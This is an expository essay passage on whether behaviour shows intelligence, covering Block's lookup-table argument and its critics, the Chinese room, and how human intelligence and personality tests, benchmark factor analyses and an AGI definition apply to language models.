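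6. A person and such a machine could match in everything they do or would do, though only the person is intelligent. So whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

Block calls the conclusion in step 6 psychologism. By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, not degrees of cleverness. He thinks the argument also applies to behaviour other than typing. A creature with eyes like film cameras, which record grids of black and white dots, could receive only finitely many sequences of pictures in a given time. Programmers could list those sequences too and build a robot that acted sensibly in every situation by looking up its next movement.

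People are most likely to dispute step 4. Block writes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and he defends this with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves against the other, so that they are really playing each other. Anyone who thought Jones was a genius would change their mind on learning this, and nobody would accuse them of redefining the word. Block concludes that our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows that good performance can be misleading.

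Block denies that psychologism is prejudice against minds unlike ours. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose brains process information differently from ours. He says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. He claims only that at least one kind of processing, looking up ready-made replies, rules intelligence out. He thinks the lookup machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, though he admits he can't say much about what that richness is. He compares himself to someone who has no better definition of life but can still reject one that counts paper clips as alive.

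### Why Block argues from capacities

Block argues against a stronger view than the crudest form of behaviourism, which defines intelligence as passing Turing's test. A program might pass that test by luck or because the judge was gullible. Block therefore drops the judge and grants, for the sake of argument, that behaviourists can define a "sensible" reply without mentioning thought.

A better view identifies intelligence with a disposition to reply sensibly. But people who are paralysed, or who think it wise to play dumb, are intelligent and lack this disposition. Block therefore replaces the disposition with a capacity. The paralysed person would reply sensibly if her muscles worked, and the reluctant one would if he wanted to. On the resulting view, which Block calls the neo-Turing Test conception, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they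 may be".

Those last words refer to counterfactual behaviour, meaning what the machine would have said in reply to questions that nobody asked. If Block had described a machine that only did well in some actual conversations, a behaviourist could have said that a question nobody had tried would have exposed it, as Pfungst's questions exposed Hans. But the table has a sensible reply to every possible question, so no question can expose it.

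The older objections to behaviourism don't work against this view. Hilary Putnam imagined people so stoical that they felt pain and never showed it, and perfect actors who showed pain without feeling it. It is much harder to imagine a stupid person who could pretend to be intelligent, perfectly and under any questioning. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber illustrates the difference in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). A boy can fake a cold to stay home from school, because a cold has a hidden cause, but someone who speaks perfect Italian for an hour can't be faking fluency. Block's machine is meant to show that intelligence is more like a cold than like fluency in Italian.

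### The size of the table

Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of plausible texts. By that estimate, there are about 2¹⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁵¹, sensible conversations of 1,500 characters (about 300 words). Physicists commonly put the number of atoms in the observable universe at around 10⁸⁰. Even if each of those atoms contained a universe of atoms, and so on for five levels of universes, there would be only 10⁴⁰⁰ atoms at the last level.

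The tree is smaller because it needs only one reply to each remark. If the judge types half of the 1,500 characters, only those 750 multiply the possibilities, and the total falls to about 10²²⁶. But Shannon's estimate leaves out the gibberish a judge could type, and 300 words is a short conversation. For an hour, Block estimates 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, based on a hundred sentences of twenty words each.

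The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, counts more carefully. He lets the judge type up to 500 characters per turn, mostly in common words, which allows about 10³⁶⁷ different remarks. He estimates that the tree for fifty exchanges would have about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes, though his figures multiply out to more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰.

Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because a definition must hold in every possible case. No possible universe contains a married bachelor, whatever its physics. Likewise, if intelligence were simply the capacity to reply sensibly, no possible universe would contain an unintelligent thing with that capacity. One coherent description of such a thing is therefore enough to refute the definition.

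A behaviourist might fall back on the claim that a law of psychology connects sensible replies with intelligence. Block replies that the table is ruled out by a limit on how much information fits into a given space, which is a matter of physics. If matter could hold more information and human psychology stayed the same, the supposed law of psychology would be false. In 1981 he suggested that our own matter might be infinitely divisible, so that the tapes could fit inside a head, with creatures the size of electrons to do the recording. He later gave this up. *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* calls the machine "only logically possible, not physically possible", a concession that does not weaken Block's argument so long as he is attacking a definition.

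### A test that memory alone can't pass

Shieber accepts that Block is right in principle, but asks whether passing the test could still rule out such a machine in practice. He borrows the interactive proof from computer science. Suppose a prover claims that two huge networks of points and lines differ in structure, and a verifier can't check this herself. She secretly picks one, scrambles the labels on its points and asks him which it was, then repeats this several times. If the networks differ in structure, he can always tell. If they don't, he can only guess, and his chance of being right k times running is one in 2ᵏ. After twenty right answers she has excellent grounds for believing him, although he hasn't given her a proof in the ordinary sense.

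In a test of conversation, the judge first has to establish that the machine has a general capacity to converse sensibly. Shieber compares this to throwing darts at random at a board with a red patch of unknown size. If three quarters of the darts land on red, the patch probably covers at least half the board, and more darts make this more certain. Suppose the judge likewise draws 100 of all possible conversations at random, and the machine handles more than 75 of them sensibly. A machine that could handle fewer than half of all conversations would reach that score less than once in 500 attempts. With 1,000 conversations, the chance is below one in 10²⁷.

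The judge must then rule out memorising, which physical limits on storage make possible. In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, Shieber (2006) takes 10¹²⁰ bits as an upper limit on what the universe can store and rounds it up to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. At one bit per character, a table covering every conversation of about 670 characters, or less than a minute of talk, would fill even that much storage. A machine that passes enough random conversations of this length must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) applies the same reasoning to people. They can hold such conversations, and a table that could do so would be too large to exist, so the human mind is not a lookup table. No language model is a lookup table in Block's sense either, though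 critics who use the term may mean something else by it.

The calculation is convincing, but it rules out only pure memorising. Block had already suggested that a hybrid, combining a relatively small number of trees with tricks like ELIZA's, might do as well as most people. McDermott replies that nobody has shown how a few tricks could substantially reduce 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, and that a programmer who managed it would be doing research in artificial intelligence. He is probably right about unrestricted questioning.

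However, unlike real judges, Shieber's judge draws conversations at random from all possible ones. Most of Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk, which is much easier to prepare for. Shieber has shown that the probability of passing by whole-conversation lookup is close to zero, but the denominator of the odds formula also includes the probability of passing by other tricks. He says that some other argument against the test might succeed.

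### How fast the resources grow

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson analyses the table using computational complexity theory, which studies how the resources a task needs grow with its size. If they grow polynomially, for instance as n³ for a conversation of n characters, doubling the conversation's length multiplies them by eight. If they grow exponentially, as 2ⁿ, one extra character doubles them. Aaronson grants that the table is finite but points out that the resources it needs grow exponentially. He is interested in whether passing the test requires exponential growth or only polynomial growth. He concedes that extending the test to conversations of any length may make no sense, since human conversation also has limits.

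In 1978, Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence might be the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that avoids an exponential explosion. Block answers that this view already accepts psychologism, because it puts a condition on the processing inside. He also argues that if the method need only postpone the explosion for long enough, a version of his machine might qualify as intelligent. But if the method must avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, since human thinking may rely on methods that only postpone it.

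The first of these replies is correct, and Shieber agrees that a limit on storage is a condition on the machine's insides. The dilemma is weaker against his version, which forbids exponential *storage*. People talk sensibly for an hour using a brain that fits inside a skull, so they can't be relying on storage that grows exponentially, as the table does.

Block also offered a counterexample that avoids the combinatorial explosion, a computer that predicts what you would say by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. Predicting an hour would take only about sixty times as much work as predicting a minute. He thought this computer would arguably not be thinking, and neither would a robot that worked out its replies from a description of your psychological mechanisms. Shieber reports that Block later said the claim about the robot went too far.

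### Who wrote the table

Block says that all the intelligence the machine exhibits belongs to its programmers. If the table produces a clever pun, one of them had already thought of that pun for that point in the conversation. He does not say the same of every program. If engineers build a machine that learns and solves problems, he argues, its solutions are its own, much as our thoughts are ours although our parents raised us.

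McDermott uses this against Block. He first imagines an actor who sits at a keyboard and answers the judge as Aunt Bertha. Entering the actor in a test of machines would be cheating. He then imagines a crowd of 10³⁶⁷ actors who each prepare a reply to one possible remark, with the judge receiving whichever reply fits. The judge is still hearing from an actor, after a short delay. Next the crowd prepares two remarks ahead, then three, until it has prepared the whole hour. McDermott sees no point at which the judge stops talking to actors, so he concludes that a table people wrote this way is only a slow transmission line from the actors to the judge.

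Block had compared his machine to a two-way radio, but someone at the other end of a radio must hear the question before answering, while nothing the judge types reaches the programmers. That difference is real, but it is not obvious that it makes the table a fair contestant. Block gives a better defence in a footnote, where he says that the same table would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by cosmic accident, with no programmers. Its simple processing disqualifies it, and the programmers only explain how such a simple process came to give good answers.

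In practice such accidents don't happen, so sensible conversation is still good evidence that there was intelligence somewhere behind it. A judge who credited that intelligence to the table would be wrong about whose it was. The Berlin crowd made a similar mistake when it credited Hans with doing sums, which came out right because his questioner could add.

### Could the table be intelligent after all?

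McDermott's main argument is against step 4. He supposes that cognitive science one day produces a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha. This would require knowledge of intelligence in the other sense, a theory of how it works. The program runs in a loop: it takes in a remark, computes a reply from its stored knowledge and memory, updates its memory and waits for the next remark.

Compilers, the software that prepares programs to run, often make a loop faster by writing out several of its rounds and calculating in advance whatever they can. McDermott applies this without limit. He gives the program a separate branch for each remark the judge could open with. Inside a branch the remark is fixed, so the compiler can work out the reply and the updated memory beforehand. It then does the same for each possible second remark, and continues until the hour is used up. The result is Block's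 table, a gigantic list of instructions of the form "if the judge has said this and then this, print that".

No step in this process changes what the program would say. McDermott asks at which step an intelligent program would stop being intelligent, finds no plausible answer, and concludes that the table may be as intelligent as the program it came from. He also thinks people go wrong by picturing a clerk who looks things up and judging the machine by what the clerk understands.

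The warning about the clerk is a good one, but the main argument has two problems. First, a series of small steps can add up to a large difference without any step being decisive, as when someone removes a heap of sand grain by grain. Second, to work out Aunt Bertha's reply to a remark, the compiler has to run the model's reasoning on that remark. If running the model counts as thinking, then the thinking for every possible conversation happens during compilation, and very little is left for the test. The finished table would be a recording of that thinking, and McDermott himself disqualifies tables that record the thinking of actors. So step 4 still looks true, though McDermott has shown that it needs more defence than a comparison with a toaster.

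### Whether the fault lies in the behaviour

Hanoch Ben-Yami accepts that the machine has no intelligence but rejects Block's explanation. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), he argues that it lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its processing. If he is right, step 6 doesn't follow, and the example even supports a form of behaviourism. He cites Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

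One possible difference in behaviour is that the table could not discuss events after its completion, but Block replies that an intelligent Robinson Crusoe would not know about recent events either. Another is that the tree version would repeat itself word for word if two judges typed the same things, and McDermott points out that judges might catch it by comparing notes. A larger table covering a whole series of interviews would remove that clue.

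The time limit is harder to remove. Any given table must run out, whereas a person with unlimited memory, patience and life could presumably go on talking for ever. Block accepts that people may have this unlimited competence, but argues that a behaviourist can't appeal to it, because describing the idealised person means separating her memory and motives from her ability to use language, and that separation is a claim about what goes on inside her.

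The table's one-hour limit also seems the wrong reason to call it unintelligent. A woman who will die at the end of the hour can be intelligent until then. We judge the table unintelligent because of how it produces its lines, not because it will stop. So unless it behaves differently from an intelligent person within the hour, Block's explanation is the better one.

### Searle's Chinese room

A year before Block's paper, the philosopher John Searle published a thought experiment that people often confuse with Block's. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People pass in Chinese writing, and he matches the shapes against the rules and passes out other shapes. His answers look like a native speaker's to readers outside, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, since the man does everything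 a computer running the program would do.

Block objects only to one absurdly simple program, and he thinks that some machines that manipulate symbols are intelligent. Searle's objection is much wider because it covers every program, however rich its processing.

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rules and the paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. Defenders can say that he would then be running a second mind he has no access to, which is strange but not contradictory. McDermott thinks Searle repeats the mistake of the clerk by choosing one part of a computer, imagining a person in its place and asking what that person understands. This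 objection fits the original room better than the version in which the man memorises the rules. Even in that version, Searle assumes that the man would understand whatever the system understood, which his opponents deny.

### What is left of the behavioural criterion

Block's argument damages the constitutive reading in all the forms he considers, whether intelligence is taken to be passing a test, a disposition to reply sensibly or a capacity to do so. The size of the table is no defence against the argument. McDermott's or Ben-Yami's argument could save the reading if it were right, but neither is convincing. A behaviourist can add Shieber's condition on storage, and the resulting claim may be true, but it is no longer about behaviour alone.

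Intelligent behaviour can still be evidence of intelligence, and Block himself writes that performance is evidence for competence. McDermott quotes Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who argue that Turing claimed only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in his game thinks, so a table that can't exist doesn't refute him. McDermott agrees that Turing was not defining thinking, but can't see what difference possible worlds make. The restriction to the actual world matters a good deal to someone judging a real machine, because it lets her ignore a table larger than the universe. She still has to allow for smaller tables combined with tricks, so her evidence is better if she asks questions that nobody would have prepared for.

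If Searle's argument works, it also undermines the evidential reading for computers. A computer could not understand anything merely by running a program, so its good answers would not be evidence that the program had given it understanding. Behaviour could still be evidence about people and animals, because Searle thinks their brains have powers that a program lacks. If the systems reply is right, a computer's behaviour can be evidence that it understands, and Block's narrower conclusion still stands.

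## Intelligence tests for people, and what they measure when a language model takes them

Block asked whether a machine could behave intelligently without having any intelligence. Intelligence tests began with a different question, which was how one child compares with another. Schools wanted to know this, and early in the twentieth century psychologists began using standard sets of tasks to find out. Researchers now give language models many of the same tasks and report the results on the same scales. Whether a model's score means the same thing as a person's depends on what the person's score is evidence of.

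### Binet's scale and Spearman's factor

In 1904 the French government set up a commission on children who could not keep up in ordinary classes. The psychologist Alfred Binet, one of its members, did not trust the impressions of doctors and teachers to identify these children. In 1905 he and the physician Théodore Simon published a scale of thirty short tasks in order of difficulty. In the first, the examiner checked whether a child's eyes followed a lighted match. In later tasks the child had to name objects in a picture or repeat a string of digits, and in the last the child had to explain the difference between two abstract words. Binet and Simon had tried the tasks on ordinary children of several ages, so an examiner could see what age a child's performance was typical of.

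Binet and Simon avoided tasks that depended heavily on school lessons, because they wanted to tell a slow child from a badly taught one. They could build their scale without a theory of how intelligence works, since they only needed tasks that older children usually managed and younger ones usually did not. Binet warned that the scale ranked children but did not measure intelligence the way a ruler measures length.

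Meanwhile the English psychologist Charles Spearman had noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, describes how often later researchers have found the same pattern, which psychologists call the positive manifold. Spearman explained it by a single general factor, g, that contributes to every test:

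score on a test = loading × general factor + remainder

The loading measures how strongly a test depends on the general factor, and the remainder covers everything else, including luck. If scores are in standard units and the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. In people, the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in scores across a set of tests.

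In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores can correlate without a single general ability behind them. Suppose the mind has a great many small, independent processes and every test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests will then share about half of the processes they use, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5, though no process is general. Other theorists propose that abilities start out separate and help each other grow. Krakauer therefore distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical regularity in scores, from psychological g, a supposed cause of it. Psychometric g is well established, since the general factors from different sets of tests correlate with each other above 0.95, and the factor predicts school and job performance. This evidence is all behavioural, so it doesn't show what mechanism produces the regularity.

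### What the tests test

In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *The New Republic* that "intelligence is what the tests test". The magazine had recently published the journalist Walter Lippmann's attacks on the sweeping conclusions that psychologists drew from testing American soldiers. Boring meant his line as a starting point, though people often quote it as a joke or a confession. He thought psychologists should first define intelligence as the capacity to do well in the tests, and widen the definition only as observation allowed.

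If we treat the definition as more than a starting point, no test can be wrong. Two tests that rank the same children differently would measure two different intelligences. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the standard answer in 1955 with the idea of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. On this evidential reading, a test score is evidence of the property, which is not identical with any test. The property belongs to a theory that makes many predictions, for example that children with high scores will learn unfamiliar material faster and do well on other tests of the same ability. If the predictions fail, something is wrong with the test or the theory.

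The 1970 California lawsuit *Diana v. State Board of Education* shows how a test can mismeasure someone. Schools had placed nine Mexican American children in classes for the "mentally retarded" because of their scores on IQ tests in English. When a bilingual examiner retested them and let them use Spanish, their scores rose by about 15 points on average, and most of them cleared the cutoff. People often score a little higher when they retake a test, but seldom by that much. The children's ability had presumably not changed between the two tests, but the first test had also measured their English. In a settlement, the state agreed to have such children tested in their home language.

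### The same score from a student and from a model

Psychologists have a condition that the English test violated. Measurement invariance holds when

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

People of equal ability should have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to, though the groups need not do equally well. This condition failed for the Californian children because a Spanish speaker scored lower on the English test than an equally able English speaker would have.

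With language models it can fail in the other direction. Suppose a student and a model each score 90% on an exam in game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. Say that anyone who understands the subject, human or machine, reaches that mark nine times in ten. A student who does not understand it might get there one time in twenty. A model trained on thousands of similar exams with their solutions might get there eight times in ten without understanding. If we thought understanding as likely as not beforehand, Bayes's theorem gives:

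- for the student, 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05), or about 95%
- for the model, 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%

Suppose the student and the model then face a new kind of task, such as advising a firm on an auction unlike any in the exams. If those who understand succeed 85% of the time and those who don't succeed 20% of the time, the student would have about an 82% chance of success and the model about 54%. These figures are invented, but they show that the same mark can support quite different predictions, because the two kinds of test-taker differ in how often they can reach it without the ability. More exams of the same sort would help little, for the same reason that more sums from von Osten did not help with Hans.

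A low score can also underestimate a machine's competence. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play an employee who repeatedly chooses whether to work or shirk while a computerised employer chooses whether to inspect. To do well, players must anticipate what the employer expects. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points a round, far below the 67 human players. When the prompt asked it to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, it averaged 27.8, which was not significantly different from the human players. Its first score reflected its performance under one prompt and underestimated what it could do. Sohail and colleagues also fitted mathematical models of several strategies to the players' choices, since two players can earn the same payoff in different ways.

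### One factor among many models

Factor analysis needs a population to compare, and until about 2023 there were too few capable language models to form one. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) made an early case for applying it to them. In such studies, models take the place of people, and benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for machines, take the place of tests.

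The positive manifold also appears among language models. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), an early analysis of 29 models found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between 12 benchmarks across 591 models. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation, and there was also a narrower factor for knowledge, reading and writing. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

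Krakauer gets the highest figure, 90%, from 19 models with scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. The figure is this high partly because later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything. Pooling them is like testing five-year-olds together with fifteen-year-olds, whose scores would correlate whatever the structure of their minds. When he removed the trend over time, the share fell to 77%, still above the usual human range.

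He also argues that the general factor has weakened. It accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the following six months. He attributes the fall to companies starting to specialise. That may be right, but seven models is a very small sample, and he calls his statistical conclusions provisional.

His argument that models gain in one skill at the expense of another is also weaker than it looks. After subtracting the general factor from the benchmark scores, he finds that the remainders are mostly negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24. But the five benchmarks count almost equally in his general factor, so each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero, and a high remainder on one benchmark has to be offset by low ones elsewhere. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their average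 correlation has to be about −1/4, whether or not there is any trade-off.

The general factor is harder to interpret in a machine. Krakauer lists causes that have no counterpart in human testing: the models learn from largely the same text, and companies tune them to do well on known benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters scored higher, with diminishing returns. They prefer to speak of achievement rather than intelligence. The scores look like what psychologists call crystallised intelligence, which is acquired knowledge and skill, and Ilić and Gignac found little sign of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The choice of benchmarks may also partly explain the factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* takes the single factor as a sign that popular benchmarks largely repeat one another, and proposes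 separate tests of basic abilities.

A general factor describes how the members of a population differ, and it could be just as strong among poor performers as among good ones. So these studies do not show that any particular model is intelligent, or that its scores arise the way a person's do.

### A questionnaire that loses its structure

If a human test measures the same thing in a model as in people, the model's answers should correlate with one another in the same way people's do. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, checked this for personality, which psychologists also infer from patterns of answers. They gave two questionnaires to 365 people in Britain and collected about 400 sets of answers from each of three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4. One questionnaire has 60 statements that should group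 into six traits, such as extraversion and honesty-humility. The other measures dark traits such as sadistic cruelty.

Factor analysis grouped the people's answers to the 60 statements largely as expected, though with an extra seventh factor, but it did not group the models' answers that way. In GPT-3.5 and the version of GPT-4 that could be analysed, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-worded statements, where agreeing means having *less* of the trait. This suggests that the answers depended more on how a statement was phrased than on what it was about. The other version of GPT-4 could not be analysed because it gave the same answer every time to some questions. None of the models' answers on the dark traits were suitable for factor analysis.

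GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, which might have worried someone who looked only at average scores. But its scores on the dark traits also rose with its scores on honesty-humility, with correlations of about 0.4, whereas in people the correlations ran from −0.33 to −0.57. GPT-3.5 therefore probably has neither sadism nor honesty-humility in the human sense. GPT-4's correlations were negative, as they are in people, so it would have passed a quick validity check.

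These results don't contradict the studies that found a general factor, because the populations differ. Ilić and Gignac compared hundreds of models with one another, while Peereboom and colleagues questioned each model hundreds of times, varying only a setting that controls how random the output is, and treated the answers as if they came from different people. If a model is more like one person than like a crowd, then most of the variation between its answers is noise, and we shouldn't expect to find six clear factors in it. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also tested personality rather than ability, and only in models from one company. Their study is good evidence against interpreting the models' trait scores as we interpret people's, but it can't show that ability tests, such as those for arithmetic, don't work on models.

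### Good definitions and bad examples

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence about knowledge of concepts. It first explains that a short exam works for people because they misunderstand a concept, such as what a haiku is, in only a few of the endless possible ways. Someone who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions expose the mistake. The paper calls a set of questions a keystone if any person who answers all of them correctly must understand the concept.

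A keystone for people is a valid test for machines if machines misunderstand concepts only in the ways that people do. If machines also misunderstand them in other ways, a model can answer every question in the keystone correctly and still have the concept wrong. This is called potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend. It is a failure of measurement invariance, since a person who lacked the concept would have almost no chance of passing, while a model that lacked it might have a good chance.

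To test whether language models can use the concepts they can define, researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then had each model use the concepts it had defined correctly. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme rhymes alternate lines, but filled in a missing line with a word that did not rhyme, and then agreed that it did not rhyme.

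| Task, after a correct definition | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 |
| Produce an example that meets given conditions | 0.40 |
| Edit something so that it is or is not an example | 0.40 |

The first figure, 0.55, is on a different scale from the others. A model that guesses gets half of the yes-or-no questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make guessing count as 1. The models answered between a quarter and a third of these questions wrongly, which is bad for models that had just given the definition, but not as bad as 0.55 suggests.

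They also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and later to say which it was. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03 and GPT-4o 0.64. So as far as their answers showed, some models had no stable idea of the concept, rather than a slightly wrong idea that they applied consistently.

The weak point of the argument is its comparison with people. Mancoridis and colleagues treat a correct definition as a keystone, but they did not give the same tasks to people who could define the concepts. They only give examples of mistakes that, in their view, nobody who understood the concepts would make. Some of these are convincing, but most teachers have met students who can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium and can't find one in a simple game. Plenty of people who can explain the sunk cost fallacy also sit through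 bad films because they paid for the ticket. In Ryle's terms, these people have "knowing that" without "knowing how". A correct definition may therefore be too weak a keystone for people as well.

The researchers partly answered this objection by requiring some correct classifications as well as the definition. Models that passed this longer keystone did only modestly better on ten further questions, so the result is less likely to depend on definitions alone. This does not show how people would have done. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates should not be applied to newer ones, but the argument about what a human exam assumes does not depend on the rates.

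### Scoring a model on the human list

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They base their measure on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of factor analysis, with g at the top, broad abilities below it and narrow ones at the bottom. They test ten broad abilities, weighted at 10% each, through narrower tasks adapted from human tests. An AI that does every task scores 100%.

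| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The zeros for memory storage stand out. The tests measure whether a system can recall the end of a story from yesterday or keep to a preference that a user stated last week, which most adults do without trying. An exam in law or medicine would not have revealed this gap, because it is designed for people, and a person who forgot everything overnight could not have prepared for it. The list of human abilities is useful here because it includes some that nobody bothers to check in an adult who can pass exams, but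 that a model can lack and still pass.

The total is less informative than the profile, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge, because a system could score 90% and still be badly impaired by having no long-term memory. An online reply, *Coherence based measure of AGI*, replaces the plain average with a family of averages that penalise imbalance, and GPT-5's score drops to about 24%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores before taking the root, would give it zero because one of them is zero. None of these is the correct average, since each rests on a different view of how far strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

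Hendrycks and colleagues try to guard against shortcuts by treating success on a particular set of questions as necessary but not sufficient, and by advising testers to rephrase questions in case a model has trained on them. Their approach lets others use better tests as they appear, but it also leaves much to the grader's judgment. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also doesn't say whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted. GPT-4.1's improvement in the inspection game suggests that the choice of prompt may matter too.

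A deeper problem is that psychologists drew up this list of abilities by studying how people differ, and models may differ along other lines. In Krakauer's data, with the time trend removed, school arithmetic correlated with programming at 0.90 and competition mathematics with advanced science at 0.86, but school arithmetic and advanced science correlated at only 0.47. This hints at a division within what the human list counts as mathematics, although 19 models are too few to establish it. If the division is real, a model's marks in one part of mathematics would predict its marks in other parts less well than a student's would.

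Invariance matters less if one treats the definition as a checklist. We can test whether a model remembers an address until the next day, whatever the underlying factors are. Invariance becomes important when we use a few items to predict all the others, as we do with people. A complete checklist would need far more testing for a model than for a student. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also rejects the checklist, because human cognition is not general and is too narrow a standard. It proposes measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks instead.

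People also disagree about whether a model should be allowed to use tools during a test. A system that lacks memory can compensate by keeping notes or searching a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they hide the weakness, because looking up a note is not learning from experience. Krakauer takes nearly the opposite view, and compares testing a model without its tools to testing a literate person who is forbidden to write anything down. Both have a point, but they are answering different questions. To predict how a system will do at work, testers should give it the tools it will have there. To find out whether the model itself can retain something new, they have to take the notes away, as Binet's examiners did when they asked a child to repeat digits from memory.

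## Programs as theories of thought: the General Problem Solver and Centaur

An intelligence test can rank people without a theory of how they reach their answers. In the mid-1950s Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and Herbert Simon, a political scientist turning to psychology, set out to write such a theory as a computer program. If the program solved problems the way people do, it would be a theory of how intelligence works that could itself solve problems.

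### The Logic Theorist

*Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) says that a theory of this kind contains memories that hold symbols, some simple processes that act on the symbols, and exact rules for combining the processes. Anyone who has the program can deduce what it will do in a given situation, much as an engineer deduces what a circuit will do from its equations. Newell, Shaw and Simon were not comparing brains with electronics, and they thought people could have written such programs even if computers had never existed. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, their own program was first tried without a computer, with Simon's wife, his children and several graduate students each acting out one part of it.

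Newell and Simon announced a program called the Logic Theorist in *The Logic Theory Machine* (1956). It looked for proofs in elementary symbolic logic, which is about as hard as school geometry, and it worked backwards from the statement it had to prove. It first tried substitution, replacing the letters in a known theorem. Suppose the target is "r implies (r or r)" and the program knows the axiom "p implies (q or p)". Comparing the first letters shows that p has to become r, so the program doesn't need to try anything else for p.

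If substitution failed, the program tried detachment. To prove B, it looked for a theorem of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A. Its last method was chaining, which gets from A to C through an intermediate statement. Both methods replace the problem with a new one of the same sort, which the program could try to solve with the same three methods. It also saved time by trying substitution only in theorems that resembled the target, about a tenth of those it knew. Researchers call such rules of thumb heuristics, which usually shorten a search but don't guarantee that it will succeed.

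Newell and colleagues gave the program the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic, and asked it to prove the first 52 theorems of the second chapter in order. It proved 38, about half of those in under a minute each, and stored each theorem for use in later proofs. They then erased the stored theorems and asked it to prove theorem 2.12 again, which had taken it about ten seconds the first time, but it failed. When they gave it one earlier theorem to work from, it found a proof in fifteen minutes.

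The Logic Theorist found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. Newell and Simon submitted a paper to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* with the program as a co-author, and the journal rejected it.

Newell and colleagues admitted that they had not fitted the Logic Theorist to data about people. They had only wanted a program that proved theorems, and they firmly believed that a practicable one would have to use many of the processes people use. Their main evidence that the program resembled a human being was that it worked. They knew the standard objection that two things can do the same job by different processes. They replied that the only other fully specified method was to search through all the possibilities, and they estimated that the best version of that would need hundreds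 or even thousands of years for theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes. They concluded that their mechanism deserved to be believed because it was known to be sufficient and no rival was.

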